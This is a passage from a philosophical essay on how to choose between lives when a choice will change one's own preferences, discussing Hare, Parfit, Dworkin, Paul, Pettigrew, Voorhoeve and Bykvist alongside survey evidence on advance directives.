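In one respect, though, the philosopher's case suits Hare's principle better than the professor's does. Zeno Vendler argued that imagining being John means viewing the same situation from another perspective, so the professor's preferences would conflict after all. Rabinowicz replies that conditional reflection expresses a person's concern for herself, which may not extend to being someone else entirely. The philosopher doesn't have to imagine being someone else, since she is the one who would be living in Sweden.

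Rabinowicz also compares the principle with a rule about belief defended by Bas van Fraassen. According to the rule, if I know what I would believe in a certain situation, I should believe it now on the supposition that the situation arises. Van Fraassen showed that someone who breaks the rule can end up accepting a set of bets that she is bound to lose on, as long as she thinks the situation has some chance of arising. Rabinowicz once suggested that a similar argument might work for preferences. It could not help Hare with the professor, who has no chance of becoming John, but it might apply to the philosopher, who may well come to love fiddling. But the rule about belief also has counterexamples like the sadist. Someone who knows that ten drinks would convince him he could drive safely should not conclude that, if he has had ten drinks, he can drive safely.

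### Binding a later self

A person could also satisfy Hare's principle and still not defer, because conditional reflection doesn't remove the preferences she started with. The believer in sacred matrimony might acquire a preference to be single if she comes to want that, but still have a stronger preference to be married.

Hare dealt with such conflicts by adding a requirement that we always have an overriding preference for satisfying our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible (quoted in Hajdin 1990, *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*). Under this requirement, a now-for-then preference that opposes what the later self will want always loses. Hajdin comments that the requirement can easily look ad hoc. It is also a claim about what people should prefer, so it isn't evidence that they actually do.

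Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, in *Reasons and Persons*, breaks this requirement. He is a young socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as having ceased to exist, and the man who begs her as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask her to revoke it. Parfit thinks his wife may reasonably feel bound to the young man she made the promise to, and believe that his older self cannot release her.

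The young man's attitude is a non-deferring conditional preference, but it is not obviously about his own good. He wants the peasants to have the land, and he would presumably accept that the document could make his middle age less comfortable. He also says that the later man will not really be him. In that case Hare's principle doesn't apply, because it covers only people whom the chooser thinks of as "I". Anyone who dislikes what he expects to become could easily avoid the principle this way, but doing so creates a problem for prudence, because if the older man is someone else, the young man's whole life does not include that man's middle age.

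Viganò would side with the older nobleman. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (2023), she argues that present and future selves are both agents, equally entitled to live by their own principles, and that the present self has more power only because she comes first. A young athlete may devote herself to sport, but she should also get an education that would let a later self do something else. A later self whose core principles have changed may abandon her earlier plans, and would be inauthentic if she kept to them. Viganò compares this with Bykvist's (2003) proposal that a past preference about the present counts only if one's present preferences sustain it.

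The nobleman's document takes away his older self's veto, which Viganò gives to later selves. If she is right, he wrongs his older self by signing it. But the young man can understand her argument, even agree that his older self will have a grievance, and still want the peasants to have the land. So we should count his preference not to defer to his older self as a real one, whatever authority it has.

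### Margo

Advance directives in medicine are real versions of the nobleman's document. In an advance directive, a competent person states which treatments she wants if she later can't decide for herself. Some people write directives that refuse life-prolonging treatment if they develop severe dementia, and some people with severe dementia seem content.

Ronald Dworkin discusses such a case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo had Alzheimer's disease, and a medical student who visited her described her as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might get once she had dementia, and that she now has one that doctors could easily treat.

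Dworkin would honour the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in enjoying things, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo enjoys her days, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole. The earlier Margo could, and she thought that ending in dementia would spoil it. Dworkin thinks we respect autonomy because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Since Margo has lost this ability, on his account respecting her autonomy means respecting the decision she made when she had it.

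Rebecca Dresser criticized this argument in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many live from day to day. People who write directives may know little about dementia, and once they have it they can no longer reconsider as a competent patient can. Dresser thinks doctors and the law should protect the interests of the patient in front of them, who is enjoying her life.

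Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between them in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She agrees with Dworkin that values deserve more respect than passing wants, but argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things. In her view, valuing something requires only the conviction that it is worth wanting, not a grasp of one's life as a whole. As long as a patient has such convictions, her present values can count against her directive.

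None of them denies that a person can now want doctors to withhold treatment from her later, contented self. They disagree about whether anyone should act on that preference. The case also may not be a reversal of preference, because Margo enjoys her sandwiches and her painting but may have no opinion about treatment or about her life continuing. If so, the directive overrides her later enjoyment without opposing any later preference between treatment and no treatment. Someone could consistently sign it and still want her later self to get her way if she could understand the question and objected.

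### What patients tell interviewers

Philosophers' examples show that non-deferring attitudes are possible, but not how common they are. For *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Sehgal, Galbraith and colleagues interviewed 150 mentally competent dialysis patients. They asked each patient whether they would want to continue or stop dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They also asked how much leeway the patient's doctor and surrogate (the person who would decide on the patient's behalf) should have to override that choice if doing so was in the patient's best interests.

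| Leeway to override the directive | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

Seven in ten patients wanted a directive to be either strictly binding or not binding at all, so we can't assume that a person who writes one wants others to follow it to the letter. These patients knew from experience what dialysis involves, so their answers are better informed than most, but they had no comparable experience of advanced dementia.

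Other seriously ill and elderly patients seem more willing to hand over the decision. Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients Who Want Their Family and Physician to Make Resuscitation Decisions for Them*, analysed two large American studies of people in hospital. In the study of patients aged 80 and over, 71% of the 513 who answered said that, if they lost the capacity to decide, they would rather have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation than have their own stated preferences followed. In the study of seriously ill adults, 78% of 646 said the same.

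In *Surrogate Consent for Dementia Research*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2009) surveyed 1,515 Americans over 50. Respondents imagined that they had dementia and that researchers wanted to enrol them in studies ranging from a drug trial to gene transfer. Depending on the study, between 55% and 67% would give their surrogate some or complete leeway to depart from their stated wishes. But mainly people willing to take part gave this leeway, so those who refused seem to have meant their refusals more strictly.

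In all three studies, though, respondents were deciding how far to trust *other people*. A mother who gives her daughter complete leeway may want the daughter to go along with whatever the mother later seems to want. Or she may trust her daughter's judgment over her own, now or later, or have no view and be glad to leave the matter to someone else. The 39% who gave no leeway are easier to interpret, since they wanted their present choice to stand even against their later best interests. But the interviewers asked about best interests, which may differ from a person's later preferences.

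The evidence about mental illness is more direct. A self-binding directive asks doctors to treat a person during a future episode of illness even if the person refuses at the time. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people in the United Kingdom who reported having bipolar disorder. Of these, 463 (82%) endorsed such directives, 65 rejected them and 37 were ambivalent. Most of those in favour explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

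The respondents volunteered for an online survey, so the 82% may not hold for everyone with the condition. But unlike the dementia surveys, this one concerned a later self who actively wants something else, and many respondents were describing a change they had already been through. Their reason is the one Rabinowicz gave for qualifying Hare's principle. They judge the preferences they expect to have to be distorted, so they don't endorse them. It doesn't follow that they would overrule a later self who had simply come to like different things.

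### Lives one cannot yet imagine

Many choosers may have no conditional preference of either kind. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to expect this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences teach us things we can't learn any other way, such as what a durian tastes like, and that some change what we care about. Becoming a parent may do both, and so would becoming a vampire, her best-known example. Your vampire friends say they love their new lives and would never go back, but you can't know what being a vampire is like unless you become one.

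Paul concludes that we can't make such a choice the way we usually think we should, by imagining each life, judging how good it would be to live it and picking the better one. A childless person can't assign a value to what being a parent would be like for her. If she goes by what parents report, she is relying on evidence about people in general for a decision she expected to make from her own point of view. Paul suggests that she could instead decide based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

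Hare claims that someone who fully knows what it would be like to have a preference must have a matching one now, while Paul thinks that in transformative cases nobody can have that knowledge in advance. Both claims can be true, in which case Hare's principle never applies to the choices where people most need guidance. In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (2020), Emily Walsh similarly treats dementia as a transformation of this kind and denies that the preferences a person had before it should automatically prevail over those they express afterwards.

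Richard Pettigrew replies to Paul that we can treat uncertainty about our future values like any other uncertainty. A woman who doesn't know how much she would value being a parent can weight each possibility by how likely she thinks it is and take the average. Her evidence for those probabilities would have to come largely from other people, and Paul thinks a woman who relies on it gives up her own point of view. But many people choose careers and medical treatments on such evidence, and it isn't clear that they are wrong to.

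Some conditional preferences don't depend on knowing what a life would be like. The nobleman can want the peasants to have the land without knowing how it feels to be a contented landowner. Someone can also have a general policy of deferring to her later self, and want her to have whatever she comes to prefer, without being able to picture any of it. Paul's argument implies gaps in a person's conditional preferences where her answer would have to rest on how good the changed life would be to live. The philosopher who has never played in public may have this kind of gap about Sweden. If asked "What do you want if you come to prefer fiddling?", she may sincerely answer that she doesn't know.

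People do have conditional attitudes about their own altered selves, but the best-documented ones concern illness and incapacity. Many people want others to overrule them if their judgment is impaired, and a substantial minority of the dialysis patients wanted their directives followed strictly. Larger groups let relatives and doctors decide, which may reflect trust in them more than deference to a later self. None of the surveys covered what healthy people want if they come to prefer another career or regret a marriage, so this evidence gives no reason to assume that people have a view about such changes, or that they would want to defer to their later preferences.

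## When conditional preferences settle a reversal and when they do not

Suppose the philosopher does have a view about her possible selves and defers to both. Whether she can then get from her two deferring preferences to a choice depends on how the choice will affect her taste.

### Four outcomes

Either life can go with either taste, so there are four outcomes, which are easier to follow with names:

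| | She comes to prefer Oxford | She comes to prefer Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| She leads the Oxford life | Contented academic | Restless academic |
| She leads the fiddler's life | Restless fiddler | Contented fiddler |

Each of her conditional preferences compares the two outcomes in one column. Supposing that she comes to prefer Oxford, she would rather be a contented academic than a restless fiddler. Supposing that she comes to prefer Sweden, she would rather be a contented fiddler than a restless academic.

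She doesn't get to pick from all four. She picks a life, and a taste comes with it. If she knows which taste will follow each choice, there are only four possible patterns:

| Her later taste | If she goes to Oxford | If she goes to Sweden | What her conditional preferences favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, whatever she does | Contented academic | Restless fiddler | Oxford |
| Sweden, whatever she does | Restless academic | Contented fiddler | Sweden |
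| The life she leads (career case) | Contented academic | Contented fiddler | Neither |
| The other life (marriage case) | Restless academic | Restless fiddler | Neither |

If she will prefer Oxford whatever she does, she must choose between being a contented academic and a restless fiddler. One of her conditional preferences ranks the first above the second, so she should go to Oxford. By the same reasoning, if she will prefer Sweden whatever she does, she should go to Sweden. Her present love of academic life makes no difference in that case, because it would not last even if she went to Oxford.

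In Bricker's everyday example of this pattern, a diner ordering a huge meal wants dessert but won't want it by the time he has finished the main course. If his desire is conditional on its own persistence, he is comparing a dessert he won't want with no dessert, and he prefers no dessert. His present and future selves therefore don't conflict. Bricker thinks a real conflict can arise only when the earlier desire doesn't lapse. His example is a man with a lifelong passion for posthumous fame who must decide on his deathbed whether to send his masterpiece to a publisher.

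The diner's case isn't a reversal, because he will lose his appetite whether or not he orders dessert. The medical cases in which people's conditional attitudes are best documented aren't reversals either, because signing a directive doesn't bring on dementia or a bipolar episode. A person who knows what she wants in that event therefore knows what to write in the directive.

In the career case, she has to choose between being a contented academic and being a contented fiddler. Neither of her conditional preferences compares these outcomes, because each compares outcomes in the same column and these are in different columns. She also can't link the columns by transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), because no outcome appears in both preferences.

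To check that nothing has been overlooked, we can look for two people who share these conditional preferences but should choose differently. The two philosophers whose numbers illustrated the formula for conditional desirability are such a pair. Call them Anna and Britt. These are the values they assign today:

| | Anna | Britt |
|---|---|---|
| Contented academic | 9 | 3 |
| Restless fiddler | −3 | −9 |
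| Contented fiddler | 3 | 9 |
| Restless academic | −9 | −3 |

Both defer on each supposition, by the same margin of 12. But in the career case, Anna should go to Oxford (9 against 3) and Britt should go to Sweden (9 against 3). In the marriage case, Anna should go to Sweden, since she would rather be a restless fiddler (−3) than a restless academic (−9), and Britt should go to Oxford. Their conditional preferences are identical, even in strength, so those preferences can't settle the choice.

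If she treats the conditional preferences as rules to follow, then whatever she does, she will comply with them in the career case and break one of them in the marriage case. The test that Bricker rejected, which judges a choice by the preferences the person ends up with, gives the same pattern, because someone who defers on every supposition has decided in advance to side with whichever self she becomes.

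The reversal remains unsettled even if she also wants to be happy with her lot, so that she would rather be a contented academic than a restless one, and a contented fiddler than a restless one. Anna and Britt both have these preferences too. Combined with the deferring preferences, these place both contented outcomes above both restless ones, but they don't rank the contented outcomes against each other, or the restless ones.

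The same gap would remain if she could control her tastes. Bricker thinks a prudent person makes himself want what he gets whenever he can. If the philosopher could cultivate either taste in either place, all four outcomes would be open to her. Her deferring preferences would rule out the two in which she is restless, but she would still have to choose between the two in which she is contented.

### When the choice only changes the odds

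People rarely know exactly how their tastes will develop. Bricker leaves chance out of his theory to keep it simple, and regards adding it as more or less routine. The person then maximises expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Adding chance here shows how much a choice can influence her taste before conditional preferences stop settling the choice.

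Let p be the probability that the philosopher will come to prefer Oxford if she goes there, and q the probability that she will come to prefer Oxford if she goes to Sweden. The expected value of each choice is then:

Oxford: p × (contented academic) + (1 − p) × (restless academic)

Sweden: q × (restless fiddler) + (1 − q) × (contented fiddler)

Her conditional preferences fix only the gap within each column of the first table, so we can add any number c to the values of both outcomes in which she prefers Sweden without changing those preferences. This changes the expected value of Oxford by (1 − p)c and of Sweden by (1 − q)c, so Oxford's lead over Sweden changes by (q − p)c.

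If p and q are equal, the lead stays the same whatever c is, so the strengths of her conditional preferences settle the choice. For example, if Anna and Britt each have a 70% chance of preferring Oxford wherever they go, Oxford leads by 4.8 for both. If p and q differ, a large enough positive or negative c will reverse the result. Suppose each has an 80% chance of preferring Oxford if she goes there and a 30% chance if she goes to Sweden. Anna should then choose Oxford (5.4 against 1.2), but Britt should choose Sweden (3.6 against 1.8).

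So it takes much less than a full reversal to cause the problem. Conditional preferences alone guarantee an answer only if the choice has no effect on how likely she is to have each taste. Few choices of career or country meet this condition, but if the effect is small, a rough idea of how the columns compare may be enough.

### Wanting one life whatever happens

Someone who wants the Oxford life whatever she comes to prefer may seem to be in a better position. She defers to her later preference if it is for Oxford but not if it is for Sweden. If her taste won't depend on her choice, she should go to Oxford.

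In a reversal, even this isn't quite enough. Consider two people who both want Oxford on either supposition:

| | Cares only about which life she leads | Also longs to love folk music |
|---|---|---|
| Contented academic | 5 | 1 |
| Restless fiddler | 0 | 0 |
| Contented fiddler | 0 | 10 |
| Restless academic | 5 | 11 |

The person who cares only about which life she leads should choose Oxford in all four patterns. The person who longs to love folk music would most like to have that love and stay in Oxford, but in the career case she can get it only by going to Sweden, so she should go (10 against 1). It is therefore a bad argument to say that Oxford is better because it is better whichever place she comes to prefer, when going to Oxford affects which place that is.

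Non-deferring conditional preferences settle a reversal if she doesn't mind which taste she has, or doesn't mind enough to outweigh her reasons for wanting the Oxford life. But then her present values give the answer, and we could have asked whether she now wants to live in Oxford without asking about her later preferences.

So this answer has the faults of any verdict based on present preferences. The believer in sacred matrimony will marry, although she will dislike being married and would have liked being single. She may have good reasons to live up to her ideal, but her wanting to be married even if she comes to regret it doesn't show that marrying is best for her.

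In Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Fernando faces the same issue without a reversal. His pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he can't change his mind later. He likes the idea now, but he knows that by then he will want his children to have the money, whatever he decides today. A deferring conditional preference would lead him to refuse the offer, and a non-deferring one to accept it. If he accepts, it is because he cares about charity now, and it is still an open question whether that should bind him in retirement, when he will think differently.

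### Ranking a life together with a taste

To settle the career case, she needs an extended preference between being a contented academic and being a contented fiddler. Anna and Britt could decide in all four patterns because their numbers represent extended preferences.

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar idea to compare how well off different people are. Pettigrew explains it with the example of Aneri and her friends Ben and Camille. Aneri ranks outcomes, and she also ranks pairs of an outcome and a person, such as being Ben with a certain job or being Camille with another. Harsanyi called preferences over these pairs empathetic preferences. Aneri's are correct only if her ranking of the pairs involving Ben matches Ben's own ranking of the outcomes, and likewise for Camille.

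She then puts a number on each pair by considering gambles. The best pair is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. A pair is worth 0.6 if she is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the best pair and a 40% chance of the worst. Because one person has valued all the pairs, Ben's and Camille's numbers are on the same scale.

Harsanyi's condition requires the philosopher to defer to each of her two possible selves. Anna and Britt both meet this condition and still disagree about whether it is better to be a contented academic or a contented fiddler. So the comparison between selves comes from the person making it, even if she empathises perfectly with both. Pettigrew also doubts that people can empathise so well with a self they have yet to become. He isn't sure he could judge whether losing his own job now would be worse than being a parent whose child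 loses their job.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, gives a reason to judge a person's welfare by her extended preferences. He wants a public standard of welfare for questions of justice, one that reflects each person's view of her own good without taking sides between those views. Richard Arneson had proposed measuring welfare by how far people satisfy their informed preferences about their own lives. Voorhoeve asks whether this measure should include extended preferences or only what he calls limited preferences, which rank situations while the person's values and tastes stay as they are.

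Voorhoeve argues that people care about what they want, as well as about getting it. Someone committed to art wants to keep her appreciation of it, and a loving partner tries to maintain that love when it weakens. Someone indifferent to his own aims couldn't have commitments like these. He might change his surroundings to suit his desires, but he would never try to shape himself. Voorhoeve thinks much the same is true of someone who cares about his preferences only because some are easier to satisfy than others. A standard that counted only limited preferences would leave out something that matters a great deal to most people.

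Limited and extended preferences can vary independently. Voorhoeve describes two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes equally, but only one would gladly replace his taste for fine dining with a love of music. Their limited preferences over food are the same, but their extended preferences differ.

### The reversal one level up

Extended preferences would settle every reversal if they stayed the same whatever the person chose. Voorhoeve's main point is that they can change too.

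Voorhoeve's example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and would acquire a banker's tastes in the process. Voorhoeve measures Paul's extended preferences with gambles, as Harsanyi did. For Paul the artist, the best outcome, worth 1, is being a successful artist with an artist's tastes, and the worst, worth 0, is being a struggling artist with a banker's tastes. His present life is worth 0.8, and being a successful banker with a banker's tastes is worth 0.3. But if he became that banker, he would consider his new life the best possible and give it a 1.

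Paul's conditional preferences are deferring. Supposing he had a banker's tastes, he would rather be a successful banker (0.3) than a struggling artist (0), but he doesn't want to acquire those tastes.

Voorhoeve considers two ways of judging Paul's welfare. One is to judge each life by the extended preferences Paul would have in it. By this standard, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, although he now thinks it would make him worse off. Resources that help him stay devoted to art are also worth less to him by this standard than resources that would turn him into a banker, however much he wants to remain an artist.

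The other way is to judge everything by Paul's present extended preferences, so that becoming a banker lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But suppose he becomes one anyway, without coercion or manipulation, and someone then offers to restore his old tastes. By this standard he should accept, even though he now sees regaining them as a loss. Voorhoeve objects that this judges the banker by values he no longer holds.

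He thinks compromises will share faults with both methods. For example, one could average Paul's extended preferences over his life, weighting each by how long he held it. If Paul was an artist for 30 years and has been a banker for 10, taking evening classes to revive his taste for art would then count as improving his welfare, although he sees no value in them.

The philosopher's case shows how this reproduces the original difficulty. Suppose she will rank the outcomes as Anna does if she goes to Oxford, and as Britt does if she goes to Sweden:

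| | Contented academic | Contented fiddler |
|---|---|---|
| If she goes to Oxford | 9 | 3 |
| If she goes to Sweden | 3 | 9 |

This is another career case, but she now ranks combinations of a life and a taste. In Oxford, she will be glad that she is an academic and that she isn't the kind of person who would rather fiddle. In Sweden, she will be glad that she is a fiddler and that she is the kind of person who would rather fiddle.

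She could ask what she now wants on the supposition that her extended preferences change. Suppose she defers to the changed preferences here too, so that she wants to be a contented academic if she comes to think that better, and a contented fiddler if she comes to think that better. Whichever life she chooses, she will then get what she wants on the supposition that comes true. The derivation is the same as before, with combinations of a life and a taste in place of lives. To choose, she would need to compare the two possibilities without supposing either, using a preference that also ranks having different extended preferences, and that preference too could depend on which life she leads.

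The regress stops if, at some level, her ranking doesn't depend on her choice. Voorhoeve gives the example of a hedonist who ranks every combination by how much pleasure it brings her. She plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but when the day comes she would rather have steak. Her limited preferences have changed, but the same extended preferences still rank all the options, so she should have the steak. If the philosopher were such a hedonist, the answer in the career case would depend only on which life would give her more pleasure.

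Unless she is like this, she is likely to run out of preferences before she finds a stable one. In Pettigrew's example of a third-order preference, someone wishes he valued Handel above *The X Factor*, a television talent show, but dislikes his own snobbery and would rather be at peace with his tastes. Pettigrew thinks preferences of any higher order are rather far-fetched.

### Including preferences in the outcomes

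Under the extended preferences proposal, a person ranks full descriptions of outcomes that include what she will want in each. Pettigrew discusses several solutions to the problem of changing values that work roughly this way, and objects to each.

One view is that changing preferences pose no problem, because a person's present utilities (numbers for how much she values each outcome) already reflect everything she values, including how much weight she wants to give her values at other times. Pettigrew agrees that this would be right if utilities only summarized her preferences mathematically. But he thinks they measure real strengths of desire, which change over her life. She therefore needs to work out how the values she uses to make decisions should relate to the values she holds at different times.

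This objection does apply to someone who treats her present extended preferences as the standard of prudence. Anna's 9 and 3 measure how much she now wants to be each kind of person, not how much weight she should give to a later self who would reverse them. Anna may reply that she has no other preferences to decide with. That is a fair answer if she only wants to know what she now wants, but prudence takes her whole life into account.

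Another solution is that her basic values never change, only the things that satisfy them. Pettigrew accepts this for simple pleasures. Suppose that on Monday a friend offers to bring you ice cream on Friday, and that you always enjoy lemon sorbet more on Mondays and dark chocolate more on Fridays. You should ask for chocolate, because pleasure is what you value throughout. For this solution to cover changes of ideals too, the unchanging value would have to be something like getting what you prefer at the time. In the philosopher's table, this means ranking the four outcomes by how well each life suits the taste that goes with it.

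Pettigrew thinks this makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri, who values conformity only a little more than deciding things for herself, can become either a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation work would suit her present values fairly well. Police work would make her value conformity much more, and it would suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work would suit her present ones. If all that matters is getting what one prefers at the time, she must join the police, however much it changes her. Pettigrew thinks people who really value something would not give it up so readily.

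This objection doesn't apply to deferring conditional preferences, because they don't imply such a ranking. Anna wants to be a fiddler if she comes to love fiddling, but she would still much rather not come to love it. The objection also works only against extended preferences that rank outcomes purely by how well a person's life matches their tastes, and Anna's preferences don't rank outcomes that way.

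Pettigrew's other example here is Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but knows that writers usually stop caring about this once they have finished. If only satisfaction in the moment counts, she gets nothing from the book, because she will have stopped wanting it by the time it exists. Pettigrew still thinks it would be rational for her to write it. The example also gives a reason to doubt that deferring is always wise. Someone who defers completely on this matter would see no value in having written a book she no longer cares about, whereas Chinara could reasonably want to have written it anyway.

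Another solution is to follow one's second-order preferences, an approach Pettigrew finds close to a proposal by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Pettigrew thinks it gives the right answer for Giang, who values seriousness and has no time for frivolity, but would like to value frivolity a little more. On this approach, Giang should spend more time with his friend Gail, whose outlook is likely to rub off on him.

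However, second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. A person may prefer to be childless and be glad that she does, but if she became a parent, she would prefer parenthood and be glad of that. Or she may wish while childless that she preferred parenthood, and wish as a parent that she preferred to be childless. Pettigrew concludes that appealing to third-order preferences may start an infinite regress. This objection applies fully to extended preferences, and it is consistent with Voorhoeve's result.

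Pettigrew also denies that second-order preferences have any special authority. If someone believes that it is below 15°C but disbelieves that it is below 30°C, he has to give up one of these attitudes, but logic doesn't determine which. Likewise, a person whose preferences conflict with the ones she would like to have could revise either. This objection doesn't apply to extended preferences, because an extended preference already includes the person's ordinary ranking of lives, as the part in which her tastes stay as they are. It therefore has no lower-order preference to overrule.

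Describing outcomes more fully can even make it harder for a person's selves to agree. Pettigrew notices this when he looks for outcomes that Aneri would value equally before and after joining the police, so that he can measure both sets of values on one scale. A complete description of any outcome specifies how much she gets to decide for herself, and she will come to value that differently. So there may be no completely described outcome that she values equally at both times. Anna and Britt are in this position too, since they disagree about the value of all four outcomes.

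A standard that doesn't depend on the person's preferences would avoid the regress. Voorhoeve moves towards one by suggesting a list of goods that people with different outlooks can recognise as important, such as health, leisure, friendship, success in one's main projects and the means to develop the values one wants to have. Critics usually object that such a list fails to respect each person's own view of her good. Voorhoeve replies that, because people's extended preferences can change, measures based on preferences don't fully respect that view either. Bykvist instead keeps the person's own attitudes as the standard and compares how strongly she would favour or disfavour each life while leading it.

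## Bykvist's rule: judge each life by how you would feel while leading it

Bykvist's rule relies on counterfactual attitudes, the ones the philosopher would have if she became an academic or a fiddler. She need not share either the academic's or the fiddler's attitudes when she decides. The rule does not use her conditional preferences, which she holds now.

The two are easy to confuse because people ask about them in similar words. Someone might ask her "How would you feel about being a fiddler if you were one?" to get a forecast, or "What do you want to happen if you become a fiddler?" to learn her present attitude. Her answers will often agree, since a person who expects to love fiddling usually wants to be a fiddler if she becomes one. But her forecast could be wrong, and her friend in Sweden, who may have seen other academics take up the fiddle, could make a better one. The friend can't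 correct her in the same way about what she now wants.

Under Bykvist's rule, the same life is better for both the believer in sacred matrimony and her more easygoing counterpart, because they share an attitude grid even though their conditional preferences differ. Anna and Britt have the same conditional preferences, but the rule could still make different lives better for them if Anna would love her work in Oxford and Britt would find it dull.

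In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist uses the same test for what a person prudentially ought to do. He judges each life by how she would feel about it while leading it, not by how she would have felt about it had she never led it. By that test, what she wants today on the supposition that she marries matters only as evidence of how she would feel once married.

### Good lives and better lives

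On a simple want-based theory of welfare, something is good for a person if and only if she wants it, and one thing is better for her than another if and only if she prefers it. Bykvist looks for versions of these two claims that apply to whole lives, when a person's attitudes may depend on which life she leads.

Bykvist bases goodness on favouring, because his headache example suggests that getting what you merely prefer need not be good for you. He calls the resulting principle World-Bound Well-Being: a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it. Endorsement theorists can accept this for lives that have objective worth. Those who think an excellent life has some value for a person even if she doesn't endorse it may want to weaken the principle further, so that it covers only which lives are significantly good.

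Bykvist gives priority to attitudes toward whole lives because, unlike desires about one part of a life, they take into account how the parts fit together and unfold over time.

It is harder to say which life is better for her, because her preferences may reverse depending on which one she leads. Bykvist starts with the easiest case, in which they don't. If she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the first is better for her. He calls this Dominance. Anyone who thinks preferences matter to welfare at all should think they matter when they stay fixed, so the principle looks hard to deny.

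With three lives, though, it can lead in a circle. Suppose the philosopher gets a third offer, from Wyoming. Bykvist's example uses these rankings, to which the names of places are an addition:

| | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| If she goes to Oxford | Wyoming, Oxford, Sweden |
| If she goes to Sweden | Oxford, Sweden, Wyoming |
| If she goes to Wyoming | Sweden, Wyoming, Oxford |

To compare Oxford with Sweden by Dominance, we look only at the rankings she would have in those two places. In both, she would rank Oxford above Sweden, so Oxford is better for her. Whether she lived in Sweden or Wyoming, she would rank Sweden above Wyoming, so Sweden is better. And whether she lived in Wyoming or Oxford, she would rank Wyoming above Oxford, so Wyoming is better. Each of her rankings is consistent, and the circle appears only when we combine them.

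Philosophers disagree about whether betterness can go round in a circle, and Bykvist doesn't assume that it can't. His practical objection is that a theory that tells her to choose the best life gives her no guidance, because whichever job she considers, another is better.

### The contradiction

Dominance and World-Bound Well-Being can also contradict each other, and this takes only two lives. The grid Bykvist uses has no story attached to it, so imagine a musician who could become a concert pianist or a piano teacher. The concert circuit would make her exacting. She would feel neutral about her own life there and look down on teaching. As a teacher she would be easier to please and would like the thought of both lives, but she would still like the pianist's more:

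| | Attitude to the pianist's life | Attitude to the teacher's life |
|---|---|---|
| If she becomes a pianist | 0 | −2 |
| If she becomes a teacher | 8 | 6 |

She prefers the pianist's life whichever she leads, so this is not a reversal. Her choice affects only how much she likes each life.

By Dominance, then, the pianist's life is better for the musician. But by World-Bound Well-Being, the teacher's life is good for her and the pianist's life isn't. She can't be better off in a life that isn't good for her than in one that is, so the pianist's life is not better for her. The step from "not better off" to "not better for her" would be controversial if one option were never to exist, since some people think existence can be better for a person without making her better off than she would have been. That objection doesn't apply here, because the musician exists either way.

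The circle already gives us reason to distrust Dominance, but rejecting it wouldn't remove the contradiction. In *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010), Bykvist traces the problem to a different principle, Comparative Endorsement, which says that one life is better for you than another only if you prefer it. This principle doesn't produce the circle, because it states only a necessary condition for a life to be better. Someone who accepts it can say that none of the three jobs is better for the philosopher than any other, even though she would rank Oxford above Sweden in both places.

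In the musician's grid, it still conflicts with World-Bound Well-Being:

1. As a pianist she would not favour her life (0), so by World-Bound Well-Being the pianist's life is not good for her.
2. As a teacher she would favour her life (6), so by World-Bound Well-Being the teacher's life is good for her.
3. A life that is good for her is better for her than one that is not, so the teacher's life is better for her.
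4. By Comparative Endorsement, she must prefer the teacher's life to the pianist's.
5. She prefers the pianist's life whichever she leads, because 0 is more than −2 and 8 is more than 6.
6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other.

It doesn't matter whether Comparative Endorsement concerns the preferences she would have as a pianist or those she would have as a teacher, because they agree. The proof uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether she would favour the life she is leading, so we don't have to compare the strength of her feelings across the two lives.

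### Doing without good and bad

Either World-Bound Well-Being or the link between betterness and preference must be given up. Bykvist expects economists, and philosophers influenced by them, to give up World-Bound Well-Being. On their view, calling a life good or bad adds nothing, and a theory of welfare should cover only which lives are better than others. He calls people who hold this view comparativists.

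Comparativists have to say that the pianist's life is better for the musician, although she would be indifferent to it and would like being a teacher. They could defend this by pointing out that the teacher would regret not being a pianist, and that preventing regret matters more than giving her a life she favours. But they run into trouble even when there is nothing to regret:

| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
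|---|---|---|
| If she leads life A | −20 | −20 |
| If she leads life B | 20 | 20 |

She would detest her life in A and love it in B, but whichever life she leads, she is indifferent between the two. A comparativist who goes by her preferences therefore has to call the lives equally good for her. Bykvist finds this absurd, and it is hard to see what a comparativist could appeal to in reply, since she ranks the lives equally in both.

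### Consulting every possible self

We could still call lives good or bad but let all of her possible selves judge each life. In the grid, we would add up the numbers in each life's column. Each life then gets the same total whichever life she leads, so the contradiction can't arise.

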